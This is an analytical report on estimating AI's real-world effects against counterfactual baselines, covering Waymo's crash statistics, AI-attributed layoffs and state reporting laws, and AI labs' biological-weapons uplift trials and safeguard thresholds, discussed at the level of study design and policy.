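Waymo's estimate of 841 avoided injury crashes assumes that people would otherwise have driven every mile its cars drove. Some passengers would have taken a bus or stayed at home, and robotaxis also drive empty between trips. If people would have driven only 60 per cent of those miles, the expected number of crashes falls from 1,023 to 614, and the number avoided falls to about 432. That is roughly half of Waymo's estimate, even though the crash rate per mile is unchanged.

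Empty cars also reduce injuries because nobody is inside to be hurt. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in their sample were unoccupied. Empty cars cannot explain most of the benefit, since airbags fire in them too and crashes that set off an airbag fell by the same 82 per cent.

The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. That makes it the right baseline for estimating how robotaxis change road safety today, but a city might reasonably expect more of a commercial service. The average also combines different types of crash, and Waymo's advantage varies between them. Waymo reports 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes, for which the driver behind is often responsible.

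Some failures do not appear in crash statistics. In March 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to a Verge report (2026). On 5 November three of the company's cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280.

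California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo said the Highway 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions. It then paused freeway driving in its other markets too. The ban was Waymo's second freeway halt in California that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

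None of this contradicts the 82 per cent figure, which excludes freeways and counts only crashes with injuries. But it gives regulators little help in judging whether a car can recognise a closed lane at freeway speed. Waymo's average also combines several years of software, so a fault in the latest version could take months to affect it.

A software fault is also more worrying than one person's mistake, because every car with the same software may repeat it. Recalls are the usual remedy. Waymo issued two in November, one before it had a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

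## Job losses attributed to AI

Researchers can compare Waymo's crash records with those kept by police and insurers. For job losses attributed to AI, the main evidence is the employer's explanation, and employers have given New York State a very different explanation than they give the public.

In March 2025, New York added a question about automation to its mass-layoff notice, known as a WARN notice after the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act. GovTech's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* reports that 162 employers filed more than 750 notices covering nearly 28,300 workers in roughly the first year after the change. None ticked the automation box, which would have required them to name the technology. Giella still reported no ticks in December 2026, though she seems to be describing only the form's first year.

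Employers often publicly cite AI as a reason for job cuts. Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 54,836 US job cuts attributed to AI in 2025 and 142,393 in the first 11 months of 2026.

### Reconciling the two records

Part of the gap exists because the two counts cover different job cuts. New York's rules apply to companies with 50 or more employees (SHRM, *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs*). A layoff generally counts only if it affects 250 full-time workers, or 25 who make up at least a third of the staff at the site (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*). Challenger's count covers the whole country and includes planned cuts that a company may later make in small batches or by not replacing people who leave.

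Timing also matters, because most of the form's first year fell in 2025, when Challenger attributed less than 5 per cent of about 1.2 million announced cuts to AI. If the same share had applied in New York, AI would have accounted for about 1,300 of the 28,300 workers. A count of zero therefore looks suspicious, but a few very large employers may account for most of the public announcements. If only 1 in 100 employers would have named AI, the chance that none in a group of 162 did so is about 20 per cent. If 1 in 20 would have, the chance is about 1 in 4,000.

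The wording of the question makes the zero harder to believe. It covers automation of any kind, including warehouse robots and self-service tills as well as chatbots, and technology need only have contributed to the job losses. It seems unlikely that automation played no part in any of the 750 notices, so some employers have probably under-reported.

The state does make some checks. WIRED reported that, according to the governor's office, the labour department follows up with every employer, and employers face fines of $500 a day for breaking the filing rules. Amazon had given "economic" reasons for its layoffs, and told the department that it no longer needed people hired for the pandemic surge in online shopping. But the department was still relying on Amazon's own account of its motives. A union coalition quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's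 *SB 951* (2026) lists Amazon among the companies that announced AI-related cuts in 2025. The committee notes that Amazon said a further 16,000 cuts in January 2026 were meant to speed up decisions. These explanations could all be true of different jobs, or even of the same ones.

Evidence also suggests that employers exaggerate AI's role in public. The committee cites a survey of 1,000 US hiring managers by Resume.org, a company that sells help with job applications. In it, 59 per cent admitted emphasising AI when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". An online poll by such a company is weak evidence for the exact percentage, but the managers had little reason to invent the admission.

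The committee describes Oracle's layoffs in March 2026 as a way to pay for AI infrastructure, and reports that Meta planned cuts partly for the same reason. People who lose their jobs because their employer needs money for data centres have lost them because of AI in one sense, but such cuts are not displacement because no AI system does their work. A headline count of job losses attributed to AI may well include them anyway.

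Oracle made a stronger statement in its annual filing with the securities regulator. It reported that its workforce fell from 162,000 to 141,000 in a year, and that adopting AI "has resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce". The National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) quotes the filing. A company can face legal action for misleading investors in such a document, so the statement deserves more weight than a remark in an interview. But in this passage Oracle does not specify how many of the 21,000 lost posts were due to AI.

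The same article cites Gallup polling from June 2026 in which only 1 per cent of laid-off workers named AI as the primary reason for their layoff. Gallup warned that this figure could miss AI's indirect effects, since a company may call a cut a restructuring when AI made the restructuring possible. Laid-off workers are also in a poor position to know whether AI led to their layoff.

On balance, New York's count of zero is better evidence of how employers fill in forms than of AI's effect on jobs. Challenger's figure is not a reliable measure of displacement either. It includes people who would have lost their jobs anyway and leaves out jobs that companies quietly stopped filling, so the true number could be higher or lower.

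### Goldman's count

Goldman Sachs, an investment bank, counts 208,000 US layoffs attributed to AI since May 2023. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, points out that the bank has not shown how it counts them. Challenger's figures for 2025 and 2026 alone add up to about 197,000, so Goldman could be counting many of the same announcements, and its total may not independently confirm Challenger's.

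The monthly figures are erratic. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that Goldman counted only about 1,200 job losses attributed to AI for October 2026. According to Challenger, AI returned "in a big way" in November after three quiet months, this time with insurers and makers of consumer products citing it. The counts seem to follow the timing of a few large announcements, since AI systems probably did not stop replacing people in October and start again in November.

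Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, compares the 208,000 layoffs with another Goldman estimate, that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. The difference of 111,000 is not a reliable estimate of the jobs AI has created, because the construction figure is measured against the earlier trend, while the layoff figure has no baseline beyond what employers said. Some of the builders would also have found work on other sites.

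Goldman's forecasters do not treat the layoff count as a sign of mass displacement. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that they expect companies to continue doing little hiring or firing for another year, and the wave of layoffs to be delayed.

### Why an employer may not know

Even an employer that wanted to report AI job losses honestly would have to decide which losses to count. Suppose an insurance company cuts 100 jobs in its claims department, for different reasons, in the year it introduces AI software.

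| Posts | What happened | Software the only cause | Post would have survived without the software | Software played some part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | The software took over the whole job | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 30 | Claims fell and the software made staff faster; neither would have been enough alone | No | Yes | Yes |
| 50 | The company had decided to give the work to the software, but then lost the client, which would have ended the jobs anyway | No | No | Yes |
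| **Total** | | **20** | **50** | **100** |

All three totals are defensible, and the middle one answers the counterfactual question. However, the 30 posts in the second row would also have survived if claims had not fallen, so an economist studying that fall could attribute the same 30 losses to it. Adding up separate estimates for each cause would count those losses twice.

The 50 posts in the last row depend on a plan that the company never had to carry out. Managers may remember it differently, or may have been less committed to it than they appear in the minutes. An auditor could confirm that the client left and that the company had bought the software, but not what would have happened if the client had stayed.

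Jobs left unfilled after workers leave are even harder to count, because there is no layoff to explain. Burns (2026), in *Is California reimagining WARN for the AI era?*, notes that employers may adopt AI through reduced hiring and attrition, which do not always trigger a layoff notice. If 30 clerks retire over two years and the company replaces none of them, AI may have eliminated 30 jobs without a single dismissal, or the company may have planned to shrink the department anyway.

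Growth creates the opposite problem. Suppose the insurer keeps 1,000 staff while its business grows by 20 per cent. If it would have hired 200 more people to handle that growth without AI, then AI has displaced 200 potential workers. But if the company grew only because AI let it cut its prices, it would not have needed those 200 people without AI, so the correct figure is zero, even though the payroll is the same in both cases.

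Some of the job losses caused by AI occur at employers other than the one that adopted it. A company that uses AI may stop buying services from a call centre, or win customers from a rival that doesn't use it. The call centre and the rival then lay people off and truthfully give lost business as the reason, while the company that adopted AI has no layoffs to report.

### Klarna's 700 agents

The case of Klarna, a Swedish payments company, shows how several of these problems can arise at once. In February 2024, Klarna announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. The company said this equalled the work of 700 full-time agents.

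That figure measures the amount of work the assistant did, not the number of jobs lost. It implies that a human agent would have handled about 3,300 conversations a month. It also counts every conversation as one that a person would otherwise have handled, although an instant chatbot probably attracts questions that customers would have answered for themselves. If a third of the conversations were like that, the assistant would have replaced the work of about 470 agents. Klarna also bought much of its customer service from outside companies, and those companies could move agents to other clients. The number of people who lost their jobs could therefore be far below even 470.

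It is hard to tell how much AI reduced Klarna's own workforce. In December 2024 Sebastian Siemiatkowski, the chief executive, told Bloomberg that the company had stopped hiring about a year earlier and that its staff had fallen from 4,500 to 3,500 as people left. He credited AI. But Klarna had also laid off about a tenth of its staff in 2022, before it had the assistant, and investors were pressing it to become profitable, so it might well have limited hiring even without AI.

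In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. The company began recruiting people for customer service again. Yet in November it raised its estimate of the assistant's work to the equivalent of 853 agents. These statements are compatible, since an assistant can handle more conversations while the company hires people for the difficult ones. But the first announcement was a poor guide to how many people Klarna would need. An estimate made after one month could not include customers' later dissatisfaction or the cost of fixing it.

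### What the laws ask employers to report

Lawmakers want better figures than voluntary announcements provide, so they have had to choose a test of causation. CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) records how the test in California's bill changed several times between drafts. An early draft would have required employers to report when they stopped hiring for a job "directly and primarily due to" AI. A later draft replaced this with "caused in whole", which would have covered very few cases, and at most 20 of the 100 posts in the insurance example.

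The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which opposed the bill, objected that nobody could establish that AI was the whole cause of a layoff, and cited the boxes left empty in New York. It was right that this is difficult to establish, although its members would have had nothing to file under a test that no layoff could meet. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that businesses make every decision for many reasons, and widened the test to cover layoffs caused "in whole or in substantial part" by AI.

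That wording remains in the final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) reproduces. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026. An employer whose mass layoff meets the test must report how many jobs were affected, which tasks the technology will take over and what type of system it is. Giella reports that the law takes effect in July 2027, but the text contains no such date, and most California laws without one take effect on the following 1 January.

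Before the bill passed, the legislature dropped the requirement to report a halt in hiring. California's employment department must instead study the subject and report by January 2028. So the law won't cover the insurer's 30 retiring clerks or any other gradual displacement.

The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) would require listed companies and federal agencies to report every quarter on layoffs "substantially due to" AI, jobs they decided not to fill, people they hired because of AI, and people they are retraining. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the bill in November 2025, and House members introduced a version in June 2026. Congress has not passed it.

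New York's AI Labor Information Act has the broadest test. The bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), would require listed companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to estimate each year how many people they had displaced "due in full or in part" to AI. They would also estimate cuts in hours, new hires and unfilled posts. Under this test, the insurer would report all 100 posts.

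A small change in wording between drafts altered the baseline. An earlier version referred to displacement due to "increased use" of AI, which compares this year with one in which the company used as much AI as before. The version that passed refers to "use", which implies a comparison with having no AI. A company that has used the same chatbot for three years would have had nothing to report in the third year under the earlier wording, but it could now argue for or against reporting a job it would have created that year if the chatbot had never existed.

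The legislature passed the act in June 2026. In August, its sponsors and several unions urged Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). Lawmakers were still pressing her in September, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026). She has until the end of the year to sign or veto it. If she signs, the first reports will be due on 1 March 2027.

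Connecticut's law, which Governor Ned Lamont signed in June 2026, has been in force since October. As Giella describes it, employers must consider in their layoff notices whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technological changes. A connection is a looser standard than a substantial cause, so the insurer might report more posts in Connecticut than in California.

| Measure | Status | Test | Provision for checking the answer |
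|---|---|---|---|
| New York layoff form | In use since March 2025 | Technology "contributed" | Department follows up with employers |
| Connecticut | In force since October 2026 | Cuts connected to AI or other technology | No audit reported |
| California SB 951 | Signed September 2026 | "in whole or in substantial part" | Labor Commissioner can examine an employer's records during an investigation |
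| New York AI Labor Information Act | Passed; awaiting governor | "in full or in part" | None; fines only for not reporting |
| Federal bill | Introduced | "substantially due to" | None |

None of these measures requires a routine audit. California comes closest, because its existing layoff law lets the Labor Commissioner examine a company's books. But the commissioner would need a reason to investigate, and the daily penalty is for failing to send a notice. It is less clear whether the penalty covers an employer that sends its notice on time but does not mention AI.

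The New York State Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Workforce Impact Transparency Act* (2025) would set up a two-year pilot to evaluate compliance and the accuracy of the data. The bill is still in committee.

Staffing plans from before the company adopted AI would give an auditor some evidence, because managers wrote them before they had any reason to influence the answer. None of the measures calls for these plans. Employers report only a final number, or a yes or no, and choose the baseline themselves.

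Employers are likely to report AI job losses less reliably when reporting them costs more. Early drafts of SB 951 would have given workers displaced by AI first claim on other jobs at the company. Another New York bill, described by the National Law Review, would give them 90 days of continued pay or retraining, with fines of up to $10,000 a day for wilful violations. These protections might help the workers who receive them, but they would also give employers a strong reason to blame the economy. When job cuts have several motives, an employer could usually do so without lying. State Senator Michelle Hinchey's original version of the AI Labor Information Act would have created the same incentive by taxing companies for displacing workers.

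Some critics doubt that any reporting rule can work. David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that most AI tools make people more productive instead of replacing them outright, so employers will answer inconsistently. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law suggests that New York should work with AI labs to find out how people use AI.

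### What AI developers can measure

AI developers have information about how their products are used that no employer or government has, and they have published estimates of which jobs those products could affect. A developer may benefit from a high estimate because it advertises the product, or from a low one because it reassures legislators.

OpenAI's best-known estimate measures exposure. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time needed to do it without lowering the quality. Human raters and GPT-4 judged thousands of tasks from a US government database of occupations. Including software built on such models, the paper estimated that about 80 per cent of American workers had jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and about 19 per cent had jobs in which at least half were.

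Exposure alone is not enough to predict how many jobs will be lost. Suppose 40 per cent of the work in an office of 100 people takes half as long with AI. The office can then produce the same output with 80 people. But if it lowers its prices and sales rise by 25 per cent, it needs 100 again. The technology and the exposure measure are the same in both cases. The difference is in how customers respond, which raters cannot know from reading a list of tasks.

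Anthropic's Economic Index, first published in February 2025, measures actual use of its Claude model. The company used an automated system to match millions of conversations to tasks in the same government database. It classed 57 per cent of use as augmentation, in which a person works with the model, and 43 per cent as automation, in which the model does the task with little human involvement. By September 2025 it was also reporting on businesses that connected Claude to their own software, and automation made up 77 per cent of their use.

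Such data can show AI use spreading to a new occupation well before official statistics do. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the index placed New York ahead of California in AI use, so a lack of AI in New York cannot explain why the boxes on that state's layoff form were left empty. But Anthropic cannot tell from a conversation whether the user is an employee, a student or unemployed, and it does not know whether they used the answer or what happened to anyone's job afterwards. Automating a task may free an accountant for other work, while a programmer who only collaborates with the model may become productive enough that a colleague is no longer needed.

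Each company also sees only its own customers. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that about 73 per cent of messages on its consumer plans in June 2025 were unrelated to work. Anthropic's customers are more likely to write software, so an economist who relied on either company alone would misjudge how people use AI in their jobs.

A developer needs outside data to estimate effects on employment. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) combined the company's usage data with a US government household survey. It found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022, but it did find tentative signs that employers had slowed their hiring of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations. Both results are more cautious than the public warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level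 white-collar jobs within five years. However, he was making a forecast, and the study covers only what had happened so far.

### What payroll records show

Payroll studies don't rely on employers' explanations for job losses. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to compare workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI at the same companies. High interest rates or falling sales at a shrinking company should have hurt both groups, so the comparison would remove at least part of that effect.

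If a company's young staff in exposed occupations fell from 100 to 80, while those in other occupations fell from 100 to 93, the exposed group would be 14 per cent smaller than the other. That gap would be the estimate of AI's effect. In the real data, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell 13 per cent relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations showed no such decline. An August 2026 study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, found a gap of about 19 per cent, according to Faisal.

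The method may not fully separate the effect of AI from other economic changes. Companies hired heavily in technology during the pandemic, and interest rates rose in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, so young workers in jobs exposed to AI might have fared worse even without it. The result held when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology companies, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

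The gap between two groups also does not measure how many jobs were lost. Suppose each group has 100 young workers, and 10 move from exposed occupations to less exposed ones. The exposed group is now 18 per cent smaller than the other (90 workers against 110), yet everyone still has a job. The comparison is valid only if AI does not affect the less exposed group.

Evidence from Denmark is more reassuring. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. It found no significant effect on either, and ruled out average effects larger than about 2 per cent. The data ended in 2024, when models were much weaker, and an average over all workers could hide a decline among the youngest. Danish employers may also have responded differently from American ones.

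The American studies suggest that AI has reduced opportunities for some young workers, while the Danish study suggests that it had little effect on the average worker by 2024. This fits Goldman's view in August 2026, reported by Wilkins, that the effects were visible but limited to "a narrow set of industries and workers". The studies also suggest that layoff announcements are a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs, since much of it may come from companies not hiring people in their early twenties.

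The payroll studies rely partly on work by AI developers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations using the exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, and used Anthropic's data to separate automation from augmentation. They found the decline in young workers' employment mainly in occupations where people used Claude to automate tasks. Because the outcomes came from the payroll company, a developer could not easily have produced this result by choosing a convenient baseline, though a poor classification of occupations would still make the comparison less clear.

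California may soon publish this kind of evidence. In May 2026, Governor Newsom ordered the state's employment department to use unemployment insurance data to build a dashboard of AI's effects on jobs. Employers' opinions about why they let people go would not affect those figures, but the department will still need a way to decide which occupations are exposed to AI.

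## AI labs' estimates of biological weapons uplift

An AI lab can measure how much its model helps people by running a randomised controlled trial, in which a control group without the model provides the counterfactual. Because the lab cannot let anyone make a biological weapon, it has to test people on a safer task and then judge what the result implies about a real attack. Economists who study payrolls have the opposite problem, since they can see what happened to workers but have to estimate what would have happened without AI. The lab that built the model often runs the trial itself, sets the pass mark and decides what to publish.

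### How an uplift trial works

Labs cannot recruit terrorists, so they recruit people with similar training. They use students or office workers to represent amateurs, and biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience to represent trained scientists. Researchers randomly assign participants to two groups. The control group can use the internet but no AI model, and the other group can also use the model. Labs often supply a version of the model without its safeguards, because refusals would hide what it can do.

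In a planning trial, participants spend hours or days writing a plan. Experts mark it against a rubric, a list of what a good plan should contain, and may also count critical failures, errors that would each ruin the project. In a laboratory trial, participants do harmless practical work, and assessors check whether they completed each task to a set standard.

Researchers often give the result as a ratio:

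uplift = average score with the model ÷ average score without it

The ratio depends heavily on how well the control group does. If the control group averages 60 per cent, the uplift cannot exceed 1.7, even if the group using the model gets full marks. If the control group averages 5 per cent, the uplift could reach 20. An uplift of 2 may therefore mean very different things in different trials.

The lab compares this ratio with a threshold to decide whether to add safeguards. The decision depends on the burden of proof as much as on the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 3, and a small trial finds an uplift of 2 with a 95 per cent range of 1 to 4. If the lab's policy is to add safeguards unless it can rule out an uplift of 3, it has to add them, but if the policy requires safeguards only when a trial demonstrates an uplift of 3, it can release the model as it is. The second policy gives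 labs a reason to run small trials, because their results are usually too uncertain to demonstrate an uplift that large.

### OpenAI's trial of 2024

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported an early trial of this kind. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It gave half of each group GPT-4, a large language model (LLM). On a ten-point scale of accuracy, the biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than those without it. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and too small to be conclusive.

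Critics disputed the statistics. OpenAI had compared the groups on several measures and tasks, so it applied a stricter test of significance to each comparison. This is sound practice, because if a model has no effect and researchers make 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5 per cent threshold, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will look significant by luck. A common remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of comparisons, which would give 0.25 per cent in this example. But OpenAI acknowledged that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant without the correction, and the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that the correction had made a worrying result look harmless.

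The correction reduces false alarms, but its strictness makes it more likely that a real effect will be missed. That trade-off is right for a company trying to prove that its drug works, but in a test for danger, missing a real effect is usually the more serious mistake. OpenAI used a standard method and need not have had an ulterior motive, but the method favoured the answer that was more convenient for a company already selling GPT-4.

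Some readers took the inconclusive result as a finding of no effect. A post on the forum LessWrong was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*. "Also" refers to a RAND trial, published a week earlier, that had found no statistically significant difference either. RAND's participants had used public models with safeguards on, and the models refused some of their requests.

### Claude Opus 4 and the decision to add safeguards

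Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the trials that informed the company's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefence experts graded the plans. Each group had only 8 to 10 people. Plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as the control group's and had substantially fewer critical failures.

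Anthropic had said that an uplift of 5 would mean significant additional risk. The result was well below that, but the company decided it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop biological weapons. It released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, including software that blocks a narrow class of dangerous content, and called these protections a precaution.

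This decision went against the incentive to report little danger. But Anthropic may also gain from looking careful, and a warning about what a model can do also advertises its abilities, so a lab's incentives are less one-sided than a forest developer's. The burden of proof probably mattered more than either incentive. The groups were too small for Anthropic to rule out much, and under its policy at the time, that uncertainty counted in favour of safeguards.

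In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) could not tell what Anthropic's threshold of fivefold uplift meant, because Anthropic had not published the rubric or the range of possible scores. The baseline score was 25 per cent, so if full marks were 100 per cent, no model could reach the 125 per cent needed to meet the threshold. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed rubric could help an attacker, but it is hard to see how the maximum score could. Ho and Berg point out that labs have an incentive to test too little or to under-report their findings, and that outsiders had to take the results on trust.

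Anthropic was nonetheless the most open of the eight companies Ho and Berg examined. It reported ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. Ho and Berg found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had done any. A lab that publishes a confusing threshold attracts more criticism than one that publishes nothing, but outsiders can at least dispute its figures. Meta said it had run an uplift trial for Llama 4 but published no numbers, so nobody outside the company can calculate an uplift ratio.

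Ho and Berg did not think the evidence showed that amateurs could make biological weapons with AI. They still judged Anthropic's safeguards largely justified, because the evidence could not rule out the possibility.

### Novices in a laboratory

Sceptics object that planning trials don't test the hardest part, which is the laboratory work. Much laboratory skill comes from practice and is hard to put into words, so a good written plan may be of little use to someone who has never handled the equipment.

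Early tests of uplift were very small. In 2024, Anthropic ran a pilot with eight people doing basic laboratory work and saw no uplift. Participants without the model also did surprisingly well, which left little room for improvement. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson et al., 2025), a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, tested ten novices. Those with AI did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant. With groups of four or five people, only a very large effect would have been statistically significant.

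Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked for eight weeks on five tasks. The researchers chose harmless tasks that resembled the steps of a more dangerous project. They gave participants goals, safety training and an equipped laboratory, but no instructions.

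The 76 people in the control group could search the web and watch videos, but the researchers blocked AI models on these participants' laptops and on the network. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Assessors graded the work without knowing who had used AI. The researchers had registered their main measure in advance.

That measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the control group (6.6 per cent). The difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people worse at the tasks, but the trial could also have missed a large benefit. If ten people with AI had completed all three, their success rate would have been about double the control group's, and the result would still not have been statistically significant.

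The 95 per cent range for the ratio was 0.24 to 2.62. If 1,000 similar novices tried the same work, about 66 would finish using the internet alone. With AI, the number could plausibly be from 16 to 173. A lab could truthfully report only "no significant difference", but a regulator could not treat that result as proof of safety.

Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all the tasks to get a more precise estimate. They calculated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of some benefit was about 86 per cent. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result. For 21 of the 22 stages into which they had divided the work, a larger share of participants reached the stage with AI than without it. An attacker with more than eight weeks might turn that extra progress into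 success.

The trial provides some reassurance because it makes a fivefold uplift unlikely for novices who used mid-2025 models on this kind of work for this long. The models often gave wrong answers on a task that needed precise details, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But the result applies to models that are now more than a year old.

AI labs may have helped pay for this evidence. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that it was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and its description fits Active Site's trial. If the two are the same study, blind grading and advance registration would have limited the sponsors' influence.

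### Novices on written and computer tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) got a much more alarming result in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. The researchers were mainly from Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They gave 57 novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, some of which required programming. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.63 to 6.87.

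On three of the four problem sets that experts also attempted, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The comparison may overstate the novices' advantage, because the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Ten of the trial's participants also alternated between working with and without AI instead of being assigned at random, and a few people found some of the questions online. The researchers could not rule out that control-group members had used AI elsewhere, although that would have made the uplift look smaller. None of these problems seems large enough to explain a fourfold difference.

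The result probably differs from Active Site's because the work was different. A novice can copy a model's answer to a written question but has to carry out laboratory work by hand. Newer models can't explain the difference, since both trials used models from around mid-2025. Models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them, which suggests that the novices sometimes ignored good answers or asked poor questions.

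*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, also concludes that uplift may be much greater in digital work than in the laboratory. It suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. OpenAI's trial is consistent with this, as the experts gained more than the students. Active Site and Los Alamos tested only novices, so their results may understate how much AI could help a trained biologist.

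An attacker has to complete every essential step, so a fourfold gain in the accuracy of answers does not make an attack four times as likely to succeed. The gain may make no difference if one step remains impossible, but it could matter a great deal to an attacker who already had a laboratory and the skill to use it, and lacked only knowledge.

### Anthropic's trials in 2026

Anthropic now distinguishes two levels of danger. A model reaches the lower level if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic is not sure that its leading models have reached this level, but it applies safeguards as if they had. Its recent tests mostly address the higher level, which concerns new weapons that could cause far greater harm.

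The table lists the exercises that Anthropic reported for three models, and how many people worked without AI for comparison.

| Model | Exercise | With the model | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Written laboratory protocol | 12 biologists | 6 biologists |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Plan for a biological catastrophe | 10 biologists | None reported |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Plan for a new chemical agent | 7 chemists | 3 chemists |
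| Claude Mythos 5 | Plan for a biological catastrophe | 5 teams of three | None reported |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Protecting a crop from disease | 6 teams of two | None reported |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Protecting a crop from disease | 5 teams of two | None reported |

Only two of the six exercises had a control group, and neither group had more than six people. In the other four, Anthropic relied on graders' opinions of the finished work or participants' opinions of how much the model had helped, both of which are themselves estimates of the counterfactual.

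The protocol trial for Mythos Preview was the most informative. Biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult but published piece of virology. Anthropic reports that those with the model did significantly better than those with only the internet, scoring about 64 per cent against 37 per cent, an uplift factor of about 1.7. Protocols written with the model still had an average of 4.3 critical failures out of 18, and no participant produced a complete protocol.

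Anthropic had decided to treat the result as notable only if the average fell below 1.8 critical failures. This threshold does not depend on the control group, so it measures whether people with the model can do the task, not how much the model adds. A model could greatly improve people's work without meeting it. An absolute standard is defensible, because a protocol with four fatal errors will fail even if it is much better than the alternative. But a determined team could find and correct some of those errors by experiment, which the participants had no chance to do.

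The trial also shows how noisy results from small groups are. Biologists who used Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, while an earlier group using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. The newer model was probably not worse. The earlier group had four days to complete 16 hours of work, while the later group had three, and with ten people in each group, chance alone could explain the difference.

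The crop exercise produced the strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might have reached the higher level. Anthropic paired biologists with people skilled at using AI and asked each pair to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three pairs with a general biologist beat all three pairs with a specialist. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. No pairs worked without AI, however, so that estimate is untested, and it isn't possible to know whether the specialists would have done better than the generalists unaided.

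### A threshold that changed between models

In April, Anthropic defined the higher level as the ability to "significantly help threat actors", such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, cause far more harm than past catastrophes. It acknowledged that many models already met this definition if it was read very literally, because they make people more productive. It said it meant something narrower and would probably revise the wording. By June, the definition required a model to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to new weapons.

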